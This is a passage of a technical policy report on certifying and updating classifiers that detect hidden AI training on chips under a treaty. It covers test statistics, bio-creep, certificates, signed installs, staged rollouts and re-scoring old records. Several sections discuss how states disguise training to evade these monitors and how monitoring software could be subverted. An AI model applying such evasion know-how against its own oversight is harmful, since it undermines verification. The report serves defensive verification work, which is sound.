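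The tests need different pass marks. A classifier trained on recordings of an archived evasion should catch nearly all of it, since Rahman and Tajdari's final version caught everything in the families it had examples of. A clear drop there is a reason to reject the new version. On disguises the developers had never seen, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier sometimes caught less than half of the training, so a high fixed mark would leave inspectors with no classifier. For these disguises, the evaluator could instead require the new version to do at least as well as the current one.

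Attacks by expert testers don't produce a meaningful detection rate, because the testers keep changing the disguise until something works. It is more useful to report the smallest slowdown in training that a successful disguise requires. If six people with full access spent four weeks and could only hide training by making it take 3.5 times as long, governments could judge whether the classifier was good enough. The evaluator needs to run a new attack on every version of the classifier, since a disguise that fails against one version may work against the next.

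The other four tests mostly replay recordings and could take days. An attack takes weeks, so the evaluator might have to finish it while inspectors use the version provisionally. If the version fails any test, the developers repair it and the evaluator restarts the tests, beginning with permitted work, because a repair can cause new false alarms.

### What hardening did to prefill

Kimpson measured the drawbacks of hardening by running Gargiulo and Kulp's original and hardened classifiers on new recordings, including those of the three runs that hid training beside customer service on the same chip. The table gives the percentage of windows that each version labelled as training.

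| Recording | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden training, quarter share | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden training, half share | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden training, three-quarter share | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Decode and prefill together | 0.4% | 16.7% |

An evaluator who looked only at evasions would have approved the hardened version because it closed a complete gap, and would have missed the damage to prefill.

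The bottom row shows how an average can hide this. Before comparing the classifiers, Kimpson set a rule that a classifier could flag at most 20% of declared work. The hardened version flagged 16.7% and passed, but only because the recordings held 850 windows of decode and 170 of prefill. With 300 windows of prefill, the same classifier would have flagged 26% and failed.

The comparison has weaknesses. Kimpson rebuilt both classifiers from the published recipe, and the rebuilt versions were about 91% accurate on the original recordings, compared with the 97% Gargiulo and Kulp reported. The two teams also used different recording equipment, and all the prefill came from one run. The result is therefore too limited to show how often hardening goes wrong, but it shows that a developer cannot tell from the evasion tests whether it has, and that the classifier could get worse at recognizing a kind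 of work missing from the test. Kimpson advises inspectors to hold back recordings of permitted work as well as recordings of attacks.

### How many runs are enough

If a classifier's true detection rate is *p*, the chance that it catches *n* independent runs in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the evaluator needs enough runs that a classifier at exactly 90% would catch them all less than 5% of the time:

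0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

The evaluator therefore needs 29 runs without a miss. Higher rates need many more, and a test that forgives one miss has to be longer:

| Detection rate to show | Runs with no miss | Runs with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A good classifier can often fail such a test. One that catches 98% of runs has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row, so a test meant to show 95% would reject it more often than not. The risk of failure grows with the archive. With 20 families of disguise and 59 runs of each, even a classifier that catches 99.9% of runs has only a 31% chance of catching all 1,180. An evaluator with a large archive should use longer tests that allow a few misses, or good versions will keep failing by chance.

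The runs take little chip time if each needs only one chip. Most of Kimpson's recordings lasted about 14 minutes, and at that length ten chips could finish 1,180 runs in just over a day. Staging training runs that span thousands of chips would take far more chip time, and the evaluator might manage only a handful of them.

These figures count runs, not windows, because windows from the same run are not independent. Overlapping windows share most of their signal, and even separate ones come from the same model on the same chip on the same day. Before hardening, the rebuilt classifier caught every window of two hidden runs and none of the third. The three runs contained 510 windows, but these amount to about three independent results.

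Catching three runs out of three shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above 37%. The 188 hidden episodes that Kimpson's signature check caught would show a rate above 98% if each were independent, but they came from seven runs recorded on one day. Seven independent successes would show only a rate above 65%, so the lower bound these data support is somewhere between 65% and 98%. To get independent runs, the evaluator should vary the day, the individual chip, the model being trained and the settings of the disguise.

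Detection of unknown disguises is harder to certify. Fifty-nine runs of one disguise provide good evidence about that disguise but none about others. To show that a classifier catches 95% of the disguises a state might invent, the evaluator would need 59 different ones, all unknown to the developers and chosen as a cheating state would choose them. Rahman and Tajdari had 20 and wrote them all themselves. For the foreseeable future, an evaluator can certify that a classifier detects known disguises but can only estimate how well it detects unknown ones.

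Similarly, to show with 95% confidence that some kind of permitted work causes fewer than one false alarm per chip per month, the evaluator needs about three chip-months of that work without an alarm. Ninety chips could supply that in a day, but ninety copies of the same job run on the same day would not be fully independent tests.

### Forty chances to approve a bad version

A test at the 5% level approves a version that falls just short of the standard up to one time in 20. That is tolerable once. A treaty that lasts 20 years and updates its classifier twice a year needs 40 decisions. If every one of the 40 versions were just below the standard, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be

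1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The actual figure would be lower, because most versions should be good. If ten of the 40 were substandard, the chance of at least one passing would be 40%. A developer can also raise the chance of a bad version passing by resubmitting it. A version with a 5% chance of passing each time is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts, so the evaluator should count each resubmission as another test.

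The simplest correction divides the 5% among all the tests. With 40 updates, each would be tested at the 0.125% level, which keeps the chance of any wrong approval over the life of the treaty at 5% or less. Showing 95% detection would then take 131 runs without a miss instead of 59, and showing 99% would take 666 instead of 299. Most of the extra burden is computing time on the evaluator's chips, but strict tests also reject more good versions, and each rejection leaves the old classifier in use for longer.

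If a version must pass on every family of disguise, testing more families at once makes wrong rejections more common, but not wrong approvals. A version that is substandard on one family gets through only if it passes that family's test by luck.

### Bio-creep

Even if every test result is accurate, a classifier can get slightly worse with each update. A new version rarely beats the old one on everything, so the evaluator needs a non-inferiority margin, the amount by which the new version may be worse and still be approved. If the margin is two percentage points and the evaluator compares each version with its predecessor, a classifier that starts at 95% detection can fall to 93%, then 91%. After ten approved updates, it could detect only 75% of training workloads, and its miss rate would have risen from 5% to 25%.

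Statisticians named this effect bio-creep after seeing it in drug trials, where each new drug had only to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it for software that changes after approval. They expected the effect to be worse in software than in drugs, because companies can change software faster and look at earlier results before proposing the next version.

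In their simulations, a company proposes a new version in every round, and an automatic policy decides whether to approve it. Under all the policies that run a test, a version is acceptable if it is no more than five points worse on either detection or false positives, and better on at least one of them. The policies differ in what they compare it with:

- Blind approves everything.
- Fixed keeps the original version for ever.
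- Reset compares each proposal with the latest approved version.
- Baseline compares it with the original version.
- BAC, short for bad approval count, compares it with every version approved so far.
- BABR, for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but allows more errors after the software has clearly improved.

In one simulation, the company tries to cause bio-creep. Each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the company alternates which measure gets worse over 200 rounds. In another, the proposals improve for 15 rounds, then get worse for ten, then better for ten, and so on up to round 100. The table gives the average number of wrong approvals in the worst 15-round period and the detection rate at the end.

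| Policy | Steady decline, wrong approvals | Steady decline, final detection | Ups and downs, wrong approvals | Ups and downs, final detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | Uninformative classifier | 15.0 | 71% |
| Fixed | 0 | 79% | 0 | 70% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 72% | 0.02 | 80% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 78% | 6.30 | 75% |
| BAC | 0 | 78% | 0 | 80% |
| BABR | 0 | 78% | 0 | 80% |

Reset failed when the proposals declined steadily. It approved about nine of them, which left the classifier with a detection rate seven points lower and a false positive rate seven points higher than the original's. Baseline resisted this decline but failed when quality went up and down, because the original version was so poor that a proposal could be much worse than the current version and still beat the original. An evaluator that copied either policy would therefore be safe only if it could predict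 how the classifier would develop.

The two policies that compare a proposal with every approved version avoided both failures. They work forward from the oldest version and reject the proposal at the first comparison it fails. Every comparison can use the same error level, because a bad proposal can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. BAC also has an error budget, which in these simulations was an expected 0.2 wrong approvals in any 15 rounds. Each new test used part of the budget, which became available again once the test was outside the 15-round period.

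Under the remedy, no version could fall more than two points below the best one ever approved, apart from errors in the tests, so the classifier could not decline from 95% to 75%. A version at 93% could pass, but the next one, at 91%, would fail because it is four points below the original. The annex's minimum detection rate would not be enough on its own. If it were 90%, the classifier could still slide from 95% to 91% while every version met the minimum.

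Strictness slows improvement when the proposals are good. Feng and colleagues also simulated a company that offered an improvement of four points in every round. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80% detection, but BAC took longer to get there. It averaged 75% over the 20 rounds, compared with 77% for Reset and 79% for Blind. Under a treaty, a known evasion would keep working during that delay.

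Comparing many versions takes fewer test cases for a workload classifier than for a drug, because old and new versions can classify the same recorded runs. Suppose the evaluator wants to confirm that a new version's detection rate is no more than two percentage points below the old version's 95%, with an 80% chance of approving a version that is exactly as good as the old one. This would take about 1,470 runs per version if each classified a separate set, but only about 310 in total if both classified the same runs and disagreed on 2% of them. The evaluator therefore has to keep every approved version working, along with the software it needs. When an update adds a sensor, the evaluator must keep recording the old signals too, so that the old versions can classify the new runs.

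The rule could become too strict if applied to every disguise and every kind of permitted work. It would rightly reject the hardened classifier described above for failing on prefill. But it would also reject a version that closed a gap used by a cheating state if that version lost three points on an obscure old disguise. The evaluator should report such a trade-off and leave the technical body to decide whether to accept the loss.

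Requiring each new version to catch more training or raise fewer false alarms also makes it harder for a treaty party to exhaust the evaluator with a stream of pointless updates, or to use such updates to introduce small weaknesses one at a time. Feng and colleagues note that drug companies have made needless changes, for example to extend a patent or to make it harder for competitors to compare products.

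### Why old test recordings lose value

An evaluator that keeps reusing the same held-back recordings will overrate the classifier. Suppose developers submit 20 versions, each of which catches 90% of hidden training, and the evaluator scores them all on the same 100 runs. The scores will vary by chance, and the best version will probably catch about 95 of the runs, though its true detection rate is still 90%. If the developers keep that version and build on it, they are partly fitting their classifier to chance features of those 100 runs, even if no one cheats.

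Detailed feedback speeds up the loss, because a developer who learns which runs a version missed can tune the next version to catch those runs. The evaluator should normally tell developers only whether a version passed and, if it didn't, which of the five tests it failed.

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues (2015) is a method for making test data last longer. Feng and colleagues mention it as an approach to ranking entries in machine-learning competitions. Whoever holds the test data compares a model's score on the developers' own data with its score on the held-back data. If the two roughly agree, the holder tells the developers only that, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-back data. If the scores differ clearly, the holder gives them the held-back score with random noise added. Each noisy score uses up part of a fixed allowance, and when the allowance is gone, the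 holder has to collect new data. Feng and colleagues point out that these methods cannot judge a model that uses a measurement nobody had taken before, such as one from a new sensor.

Their own policies avoid the problem by testing each version only on data that arrive after the company proposes it. An evaluator could do this fairly easily for known disguises. The laboratory keeps the code for each evasion, so it can rerun it and record new examples for every test, whereas a hospital has to wait for new patients.

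Unseen families of disguise are harder to replace. Once a version has failed on one, the developers will want to know why, and the family then belongs in the archive with the rest. The evaluator would therefore need a steady supply of new families. It might reasonably hold some back for several years and use one or two to test each version, though the withheld examples could otherwise have improved the classifier in use. If inspectors had reason to think that a state was using one of those disguises, the evaluator should release it at once.

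### When old results stop applying

All of these calculations assume that the work a classifier meets next year will resemble the work in its tests. Feng and colleagues found that when conditions changed, their policies still controlled errors if the ranking of the versions stayed the same, but failed if the ranking changed over time. In a simulation where the ranking changed, BAC approved proposals that looked good when tested but were worse on average. By the end, the approved version caught 63% of cases, while the original would have caught 77%. Averaged over the whole simulation, the figures were 69% and 71%. Feng and colleagues say that even defining a wrong approval is difficult in such conditions, and they recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably steady before using their policies.

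Unlike patients taking a medical test, a cheating state would change its training to defeat a classifier. Once inspectors install a new version, the state looks for a disguise that beats it, and an older version may well catch that disguise. Under a treaty, it is therefore normal for the ranking of the old and new versions to reverse soon after each update.

Whenever new recordings reach the archive, the evaluator can at least run every earlier version of the classifier on them. If an earlier version beats the current one on recent evasions, the statistics behind the latest approval probably no longer hold. The remedy is to retrain on the whole archive and test again, perhaps bringing back the earlier version in the meantime if it still meets the limits on false alarms.

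Feng and colleagues also doubt that automatic rules can work forever, because controlling errors indefinitely would make the rules so strict that good updates would rarely pass. They suggest that human experts might do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval for changes in between. An expiry date on a workload classifier would force such a review.

### What the certificate should contain

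A certificate that simply declared a classifier 95% accurate would be misleading, because the figure depends on the work, the chip and the disguises in the test. The evaluator should write down enough for another laboratory to repeat the result. An entry for each item might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 7, with a digital fingerprint of the code, the threshold and the rule for raising an alarm |
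| Equipment | Current probe and recorder, by model and settings |
| Chips | Five types, with the number of individual chips tested |
| Permitted work | No false alarms in 90 chip-days of each declared kind, so fewer than one per chip per month |
| Archived evasions | No misses in 59 runs of each of 20 families, so at least 95% detection of each |
| Held-back evasions | Caught 200 of 240 runs from four families, with no claim about other families |
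| Expert attack | Six testers with full access for four weeks, and a cheapest success that made training take 3.5 times as long |
| Earlier versions | Within two points of all six on every family and every kind of permitted work |
| Validity | One year, or less if one of the listed events occurs |

The equipment belongs on the certificate because a different recorder could change the scores. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to remove signals too fast for it to measure properly, which appear in a recording as false slow signals. These made almost no difference while the chip was training, but Kimpson estimated that on an idle chip they could outweigh the real signal by a factor of up to 13. Idle recordings help to set the threshold, so inspectors who bought a better recorder might need a new certificate.

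Some of the contents, such as the held-back families, should stay as confidential as the evasion archive. The Common Criteria lets certification bodies remove proprietary technical details from the reports they publish. A treaty could similarly make the version, the false-alarm limits and the dates public and restrict the evasion results to the technical body. A government on that body would still learn how well the classifier detected each family, so the families might need code numbers instead of descriptions.

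The certificate should end early if the operator installs a new type of chip, declares a new kind of work or changes the equipment. It would lapse only for the chips or work affected, so that a single new service would not leave a whole country without a valid classifier.

For everything else, the certificate needs an expiry date that minor updates cannot move. Under IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, a Common Criteria certificate keeps its original validity period when the agency approves maintenance, and the agency accepts applications only until three months before the expiry date. A treaty should adopt the same rule, or a threshold change every few months could keep an old classifier in use without a full test. A year seems a reasonable period to start with. The Android malware classifiers became noticeably worse within about that time, and a much shorter period would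 mean more tests, and so more wrong approvals and more opportunities for a veto.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide what happens to a valid certificate when somebody finds a new evasion. Under the Common Criteria, the holder can choose whether to request a re-assessment and whether to publish the result:

| Result of re-assessment | Holder publishes the report | Holder does not publish |
|---|---|---|
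| Product still resists attack as well as claimed | The certificate lasts longer | No change |
| Product no longer does | The certificate stays in force, but the level of resistance now reached must become public | The certificate ceases to be valid |

A company selling smart cards has an incentive to request a re-assessment, because customers may prefer a product with recent results. The developers of a treaty classifier would have less reason to look for failures, and a cheating state would prefer that nobody did. The evaluator should therefore start a re-assessment itself whenever the laboratory confirms a new evasion. If the classifier catches only 6% of workloads using the new disguise, the evaluator can add that figure to the certificate and leave the results for the other 20 families of disguise in force. Inspectors could then keep using the classifier against those 20 families, and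 rely on visits and other evidence to detect the new disguise while the developers worked on the next version.

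## Installing an update and re-examining old records

A certificate covers only one version of the classifier, and inspectors must then get that version running at every site. The computer that runs it may be in a building the inspected state controls, and some of the code may come from that state's rival. Inspectors need to know that nobody has swapped the program for one that doesn't flag training, and the inspected state needs to know that the program is not a spying tool.

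### Proving which version is running

A digital signature lets the computer at the site confirm that the evaluator approved a program file and that nobody has changed it since. The evaluator's computer reduces the file to a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anybody alters a single character, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The site's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. If it also requires signatures from both governments, neither can install its own version by stealing the evaluator's key.

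A signature does not show what the file does. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the file that a computer runs. A dishonest developer could show reviewers harmless source code and send a file made from something else. To rule this out, each party can compile the reviewed source code with the same tools and compare the resulting file's fingerprint with that of the file the developer sent, a practice called reproducible building.

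A labelled classifier consists mostly of numbers learned from recordings, so the parties would have to repeat the training as well, with the same recordings and the same random choices. Because the recordings include the confidential evasion archive, engineers from both governments could repeat the training on the neutral laboratory's computers and take away only the fingerprint.

Installing the right file does not help if the computer runs a different one. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) addresses this problem for devices such as weighing machines and fuel pumps. OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, drafts model rules for measuring instruments that governments regulate. In one of the document's examples, a security chip checks the signature of the first program that loads when the instrument starts. That program checks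 the operating system, which checks and starts the measuring program.

An inspector can also send a random number over a network to the instrument, which combines it with its own code, calculates a checksum and returns it. An old checksum won't match, because the number is new each time. But a doctored instrument could keep a clean copy of the certified code and calculate the checksum from that, so the test still depends on trustworthy hardware.

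Rival states may have no hardware they both trust. In Cankaya's proposed system, each side distrusts every chip it did not make, even after inspecting it. It also distrusts foreign software unless it can verify it mathematically. Different machines therefore repeat the critical calculations and compare results. For a classifier, each side could supply one computer, and both computers would score the same readings.

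Two computers can also produce different results when nobody is cheating. Processors round numbers in slightly different ways, so a window very close to the threshold might cause a flag on one computer and not on the other. Developers can avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic. Other mismatches will remain, and Cankaya notes that inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Accepting every mismatch as an accident would give cheats an excuse, but treating every one as a violation would make the agreement collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends with a finding of error or malice.

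### What the inspected state may examine

Before admitting a new version, the inspected state could reasonably ask to read the source code, repeat the build, take a spare computer apart and run its own work through the program to count the alarms. It should also be able to watch everything that leaves the building. Cankaya's network taps give the operator a copy of everything the taps send out, so the operator would notice anything extra.

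A malicious program could still hide secrets in the pattern of its alarms. One yes-or-no answer every five seconds is 17,280 answers a day, or about 2 kilobytes from each chip and 22 megabytes from 10,000 chips. If the computer reported only the total number of alarms in the building each day, the program could leak almost nothing. Inspectors would ask which chips were responsible only when the total was unusual.

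Reading the code also helps a state cheat, and Cankaya points out that attackers can practise in secret on a copy of the monitoring system. One compromise is to let the state examine all the code that handles inputs and outputs, but seal the numbers that the classifier learned. Those numbers only turn features into a score, so they cannot send data anywhere by themselves. They could still trigger an alarm whenever a particular job runs, and the state can guard against that only by testing its own jobs. Sealing would be pointless for a signature check, because the state can record its own declared work and build a close copy.

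### Two ways to install an update

OIML describes two procedures for changing the software in an instrument that is already in use:

| | Verified update | Traced update |
|---|---|---|
| On site | Someone should check the installation | Nobody needs to attend |
| Before use | The instrument needs a new official verification | The instrument checks the file's origin and integrity |
| Evidence | A seal that the update breaks and officials renew | A log entry for every attempt, including failures |
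| If a check fails | The instrument stays out of legal use | The instrument keeps the old version or stops measuring |

A traced update must not change an instrument's existing settings. If an update affects settings specific to one instrument, such as its calibration, OIML recommends a verified update. A labelled classifier that is the same at every site could therefore use traced updates. A signature check has a threshold calibrated on each operator's own chips, so changing that threshold would need a verified update, which means a visit. The visit adds less work than it might seem to, because inspectors have to watch the calibration anyway.

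Some national laws require the owner's consent to a traced update, and OIML suggests a push button that the owner must press before the update starts. Under a treaty, such a button would let any data centre operator block an update. The button could instead let the operator postpone an update for two days to finish urgent work. Any longer delay would count as a refusal and lead to the extra inspections that follow one.

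The log records the old and new versions, the time and the source of the update. In one of OIML's examples, the part of the software that keeps the log never changes, so an update cannot delete the record of its own installation. Inspectors would also have to guard against someone reinstalling an old version, because its signature stays valid even after somebody has learned to evade that version. The computer should refuse any version older than the current one unless the evaluator signs an order to reinstall it. OIML is revising its document and posted a second draft in June 2026.

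### Eight years of running two programs

Tests before installation cannot cover everything a live system encounters, so it makes sense to run the new version beside the old one for a while. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty, did this for about eight years. Its stations pick up signals from the ground, the sea and the air. Software combines signals from different stations into events, such as earthquakes or explosions, and analysts correct the list of events before governments receive the final bulletin.

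From 2001, a program called Global Association combined the signals by searching a grid of points across the globe for sets of signals that could have come from one event. Its successor, NET-VISA, grew out of a 2009 workshop. It learns from the analysts' past decisions how likely each station is to detect a given event and how large its timing errors usually are. It then looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals.

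NET-VISA began producing a complete list of events in July 2017, while Global Association's list remained the official one. From January 2018, analysts also looked at events that only NET-VISA had found. In early tests, it had reduced the share of missed events by about 40%. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared two 1,200-day periods before the change with one after it in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*. The analysts' bulletin grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day. Global Association's count fell slightly in the last period, probably because there were fewer earthquakes, so NET-VISA is the most likely cause of the increase.

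The effect on false events is less clear. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) found that NET-VISA did better than the old program, Global Association, but formed some events that broke the organisation's criteria for a valid event. Applying the criteria reduced its performance by 5%. The comparison is also difficult because analysts started from the old program's list when they built the reference bulletin, so some events that only NET-VISA found may have been real ones the analysts missed. A treaty would have the same problem if inspectors investigated only the old classifier's alarms, because correct alarms raised only by the new classifier would look false until somebody followed them up.

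Experts also worried that because NET-VISA retrained itself every week, a training error could disrupt daily operations. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes a fixed version trained on about ten years of data. In an eight-week test, its overlap with the analysts' events rose from 77% to 78%. A combined error score, which counts a missed event as about ten times worse than a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. These gains are tiny, but the fixed version is easier to test.

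Working Group B, through which the signatory states oversee verification, approved the switch in 2025. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that an expert group first reviewed six presentations. The group proposed that analysts start from the ten-year version's list, which they still review. Analysts had been getting the extra events since January 2018, so the organisation benefited before the approval. Inspectors could likewise use a new classifier's alarms as leads before it replaced the old one, since eight years would be far too long to wait for protection against a known evasion.

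### What a rushed update can do

CrowdStrike, a security company, runs a detection program on its customers' computers and regularly sends it data files that describe what to look for. The company released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather information about possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike relied on testing from March for this release. The checking program had validated 21 inputs, but the program that read the file received only 20, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* explains. When the reading program tried to read beyond the end of its data, Windows crashed.

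CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but more than eight million computers had already crashed. Many could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July.

Inspectors could easily make the same mistake, because a new threshold or a retrained set of numbers looks like data rather than software, and a newly discovered evasion is a good reason to hurry. If the classifier runs on the inspectors' computers and reads outside sensors, a crash would stop monitoring at every site at once but leave the data centres running. If it reads chip telemetry on the operator's computers, a crash could also stop customers' work, which is a strong reason to give the classifier a separate machine.

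### Staging, rollback and emergencies

After the failure, CrowdStrike added test procedures, further deployment stages and acceptance checks, as CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists. The test-ban organisation is more cautious still with its station software, and installs the latest release only on newly deployed computers. For a treaty classifier, a week might be enough:

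| Day | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores a stored day of readings and some positive controls, on spare computers | Raises alarms everywhere |
| 2–4 | Raises alarms on a random 5% of chips and keeps a log of its results on the rest | Raises alarms on the other 95% |
| 5–7 | Raises alarms on half the chips | Raises alarms on the other half |
| 8 onwards | Raises alarms everywhere | Keeps a log and stays ready for use |

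Trying an update on 5% of the chips for three days can reveal a large rise in false alarms. If a company has 10,000 chips and each causes one false alarm a month, 500 chips should cause about 50 in three days, give or take 14. A version that was twice as bad would cause about 100. The trial would miss a problem with work that runs only at the end of the month, so the old version should stay ready for longer.

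Under the fastest disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, a 90-day run takes 125 days, so each day of delay lets a state complete another 0.8% of the run, or 5.6% over the whole week. Skipping the first day's tests would therefore help inspectors very little and could stop monitoring everywhere. From the second day, the new version would also keep a log at every site, so training hidden from the old version could still be detected.

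Rolling back an update is dangerous because it reopens the gap the update was meant to close. An operator could run unusual but permitted jobs to cause false alarms and force inspectors to withdraw the update. Inspectors should therefore return to the old version only for the kind of job that causes the false alarms, and keep logging the new version's results on those jobs. If the new version crashes or misses positive controls, they should withdraw it everywhere.

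An emergency update could skip the 5% stage, but never the first day's tests or the evaluator's signature. It should change only the threshold or the learned numbers, within limits that the evaluator has already approved. A change in the number or format of the inputs, like the one that caused the CrowdStrike failure, should always go through the full procedure.

### Scoring old records again

If inspectors keep the old signals, a new version can search for training that earlier versions missed. What it can find depends on what they kept. The table assumes two bytes for each reading and four for each feature:

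| Record | One chip, one day | 10,000 chips, ten years | Versions that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine telemetry readings a second | 1.6 megabytes | 57 terabytes | Any that uses telemetry |
| Kimpson's 25 features, every second | 8.6 megabytes | 320 terabytes | Those that use the same features |
| Full recording of the current | 35 gigabytes | 1.3 million terabytes | Any that uses the current |
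| Random 1% of the full recording | 350 megabytes | 13,000 terabytes | Any that uses the current |

A full recording of a single chip would take up about as much space as the 36 gigabytes that the test-ban organisation's whole network sends each day. Features are much smaller, but they would not have helped Gargiulo and Kulp add their rule for the optimiser update, because it needed the original signal. The random sample is a good compromise. A hidden 90-day run would leave about 21 hours of recordings from each chip, and the operator could not avoid the sampled minutes if inspectors chose them afterwards.

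Because Cankaya's design leaves the records with the operator, inspectors could ask for them years later without storing any secret data themselves. But the operator might claim the records were lost, for example in a fire. A treaty would need either a second, encrypted copy stored elsewhere that neither side could open alone, or a rule that treats missing records as an unexplained alarm.

### What a late detection is worth

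Anti-doping laboratories have used this method for years. They freeze athletes' samples and test them again when better tests appear, and the World Anti-Doping Code allows a case to begin up to ten years after the violation. Re-testing samples from the 2012 London Olympics uncovered 73 violations, and athletes lost 31 medals. Many of the violations involved steroids whose longer-lasting traces laboratories could not detect in 2012.

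A late alarm from a classifier is weaker evidence than a steroid trace in an old sample, because the trace comes only from the banned drug, while the classifier detects a resemblance to training. Re-scoring also adds false alarms. At one per chip per month, five years of records from 10,000 chips would produce 600,000. Inspectors should pursue only patterns that chance or an unusual job is unlikely to explain, such as hundreds of chips in one building flagged together for days. They would then need the operator's job records from that time, so operators must keep those records as long as the signals. Even a convincing pattern would not show what model the chips had trained, and inspectors would have to judge it by the treaty rules in force when the chips ran.

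The prospect of re-scoring can still deter cheating, because a state that has tested a disguise against the current classifier cannot test it against future ones. Retrained classifiers detect disguises well once inspectors have recorded examples, so the chance of detecting past cheating depends mostly on whether anybody discovers the disguise before the records expire.

The penalty may be smaller by then, because the state has already used the model. Suppose it would lose four times its expected gain if inspectors caught it at once, and twice the gain if they caught it years later. If the chance of immediate detection is 6%, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance *q* of late detection satisfies

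0.06 × 4 + 0.94 × *q* × 2 > 1

which means that *q* has to exceed about 40%. A state that expected a decisive advantage within a year would care much less about a penalty in five. Sports authorities can take back a medal, but inspectors cannot be sure of finding every copy of a model.

Long storage also puts secrets at risk. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who inferred a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A thief might learn something similar from recordings of the current, and methods of extracting secrets will improve along with the classifiers. It would be reasonable to keep recordings of the current for two or three years and telemetry for ten, since telemetry takes little space and reveals less.

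### Cover while no version is valid

Inspectors may have to withdraw a version of the classifier before its replacement is ready. The simplest way to cover the gap is to make more visits. Five random visits were enough to deter a state with 20 buildings while the classifier still caught 6% of its hidden training. Without a classifier, inspectors would need six.

The treaty could also require operators to declare each job instead of each kind of work, and to save enough of its inputs for inspectors to re-run a sample later. This would be expensive for a cloud company with thousands of customers, and some customers would object. The requirement should last only as long as the gap.

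A third measure is to limit the connections between machines. Large training runs depend on fast links because the machines have to combine their updates to the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 140 gigabytes of updates to exchange. That takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, while an ordinary training step takes seconds. Serving a chatbot's answers needs almost none of this capacity, but the limit would badly slow operators that run prefill and decode on separate machines. Evaders could also use training methods that exchange updates only once every few hundred steps, which would cut the delay to a few seconds per step. The limit would therefore hinder cheating but not reliably prevent it.

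Inspectors should leave the withdrawn version running and store its scores, unless it crashes the computer. The test-ban organisation does something similar with a score for screening out natural events. Its experts concluded that the score might also screen out a real explosion, but Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report that the software still computes and stores it. Inspectors could also keep the full current recording during the gap, instead of 1% of it. That would take about 10,000 terabytes for 10,000 chips over 30 days, and the replacement version could score all of it on its first day.
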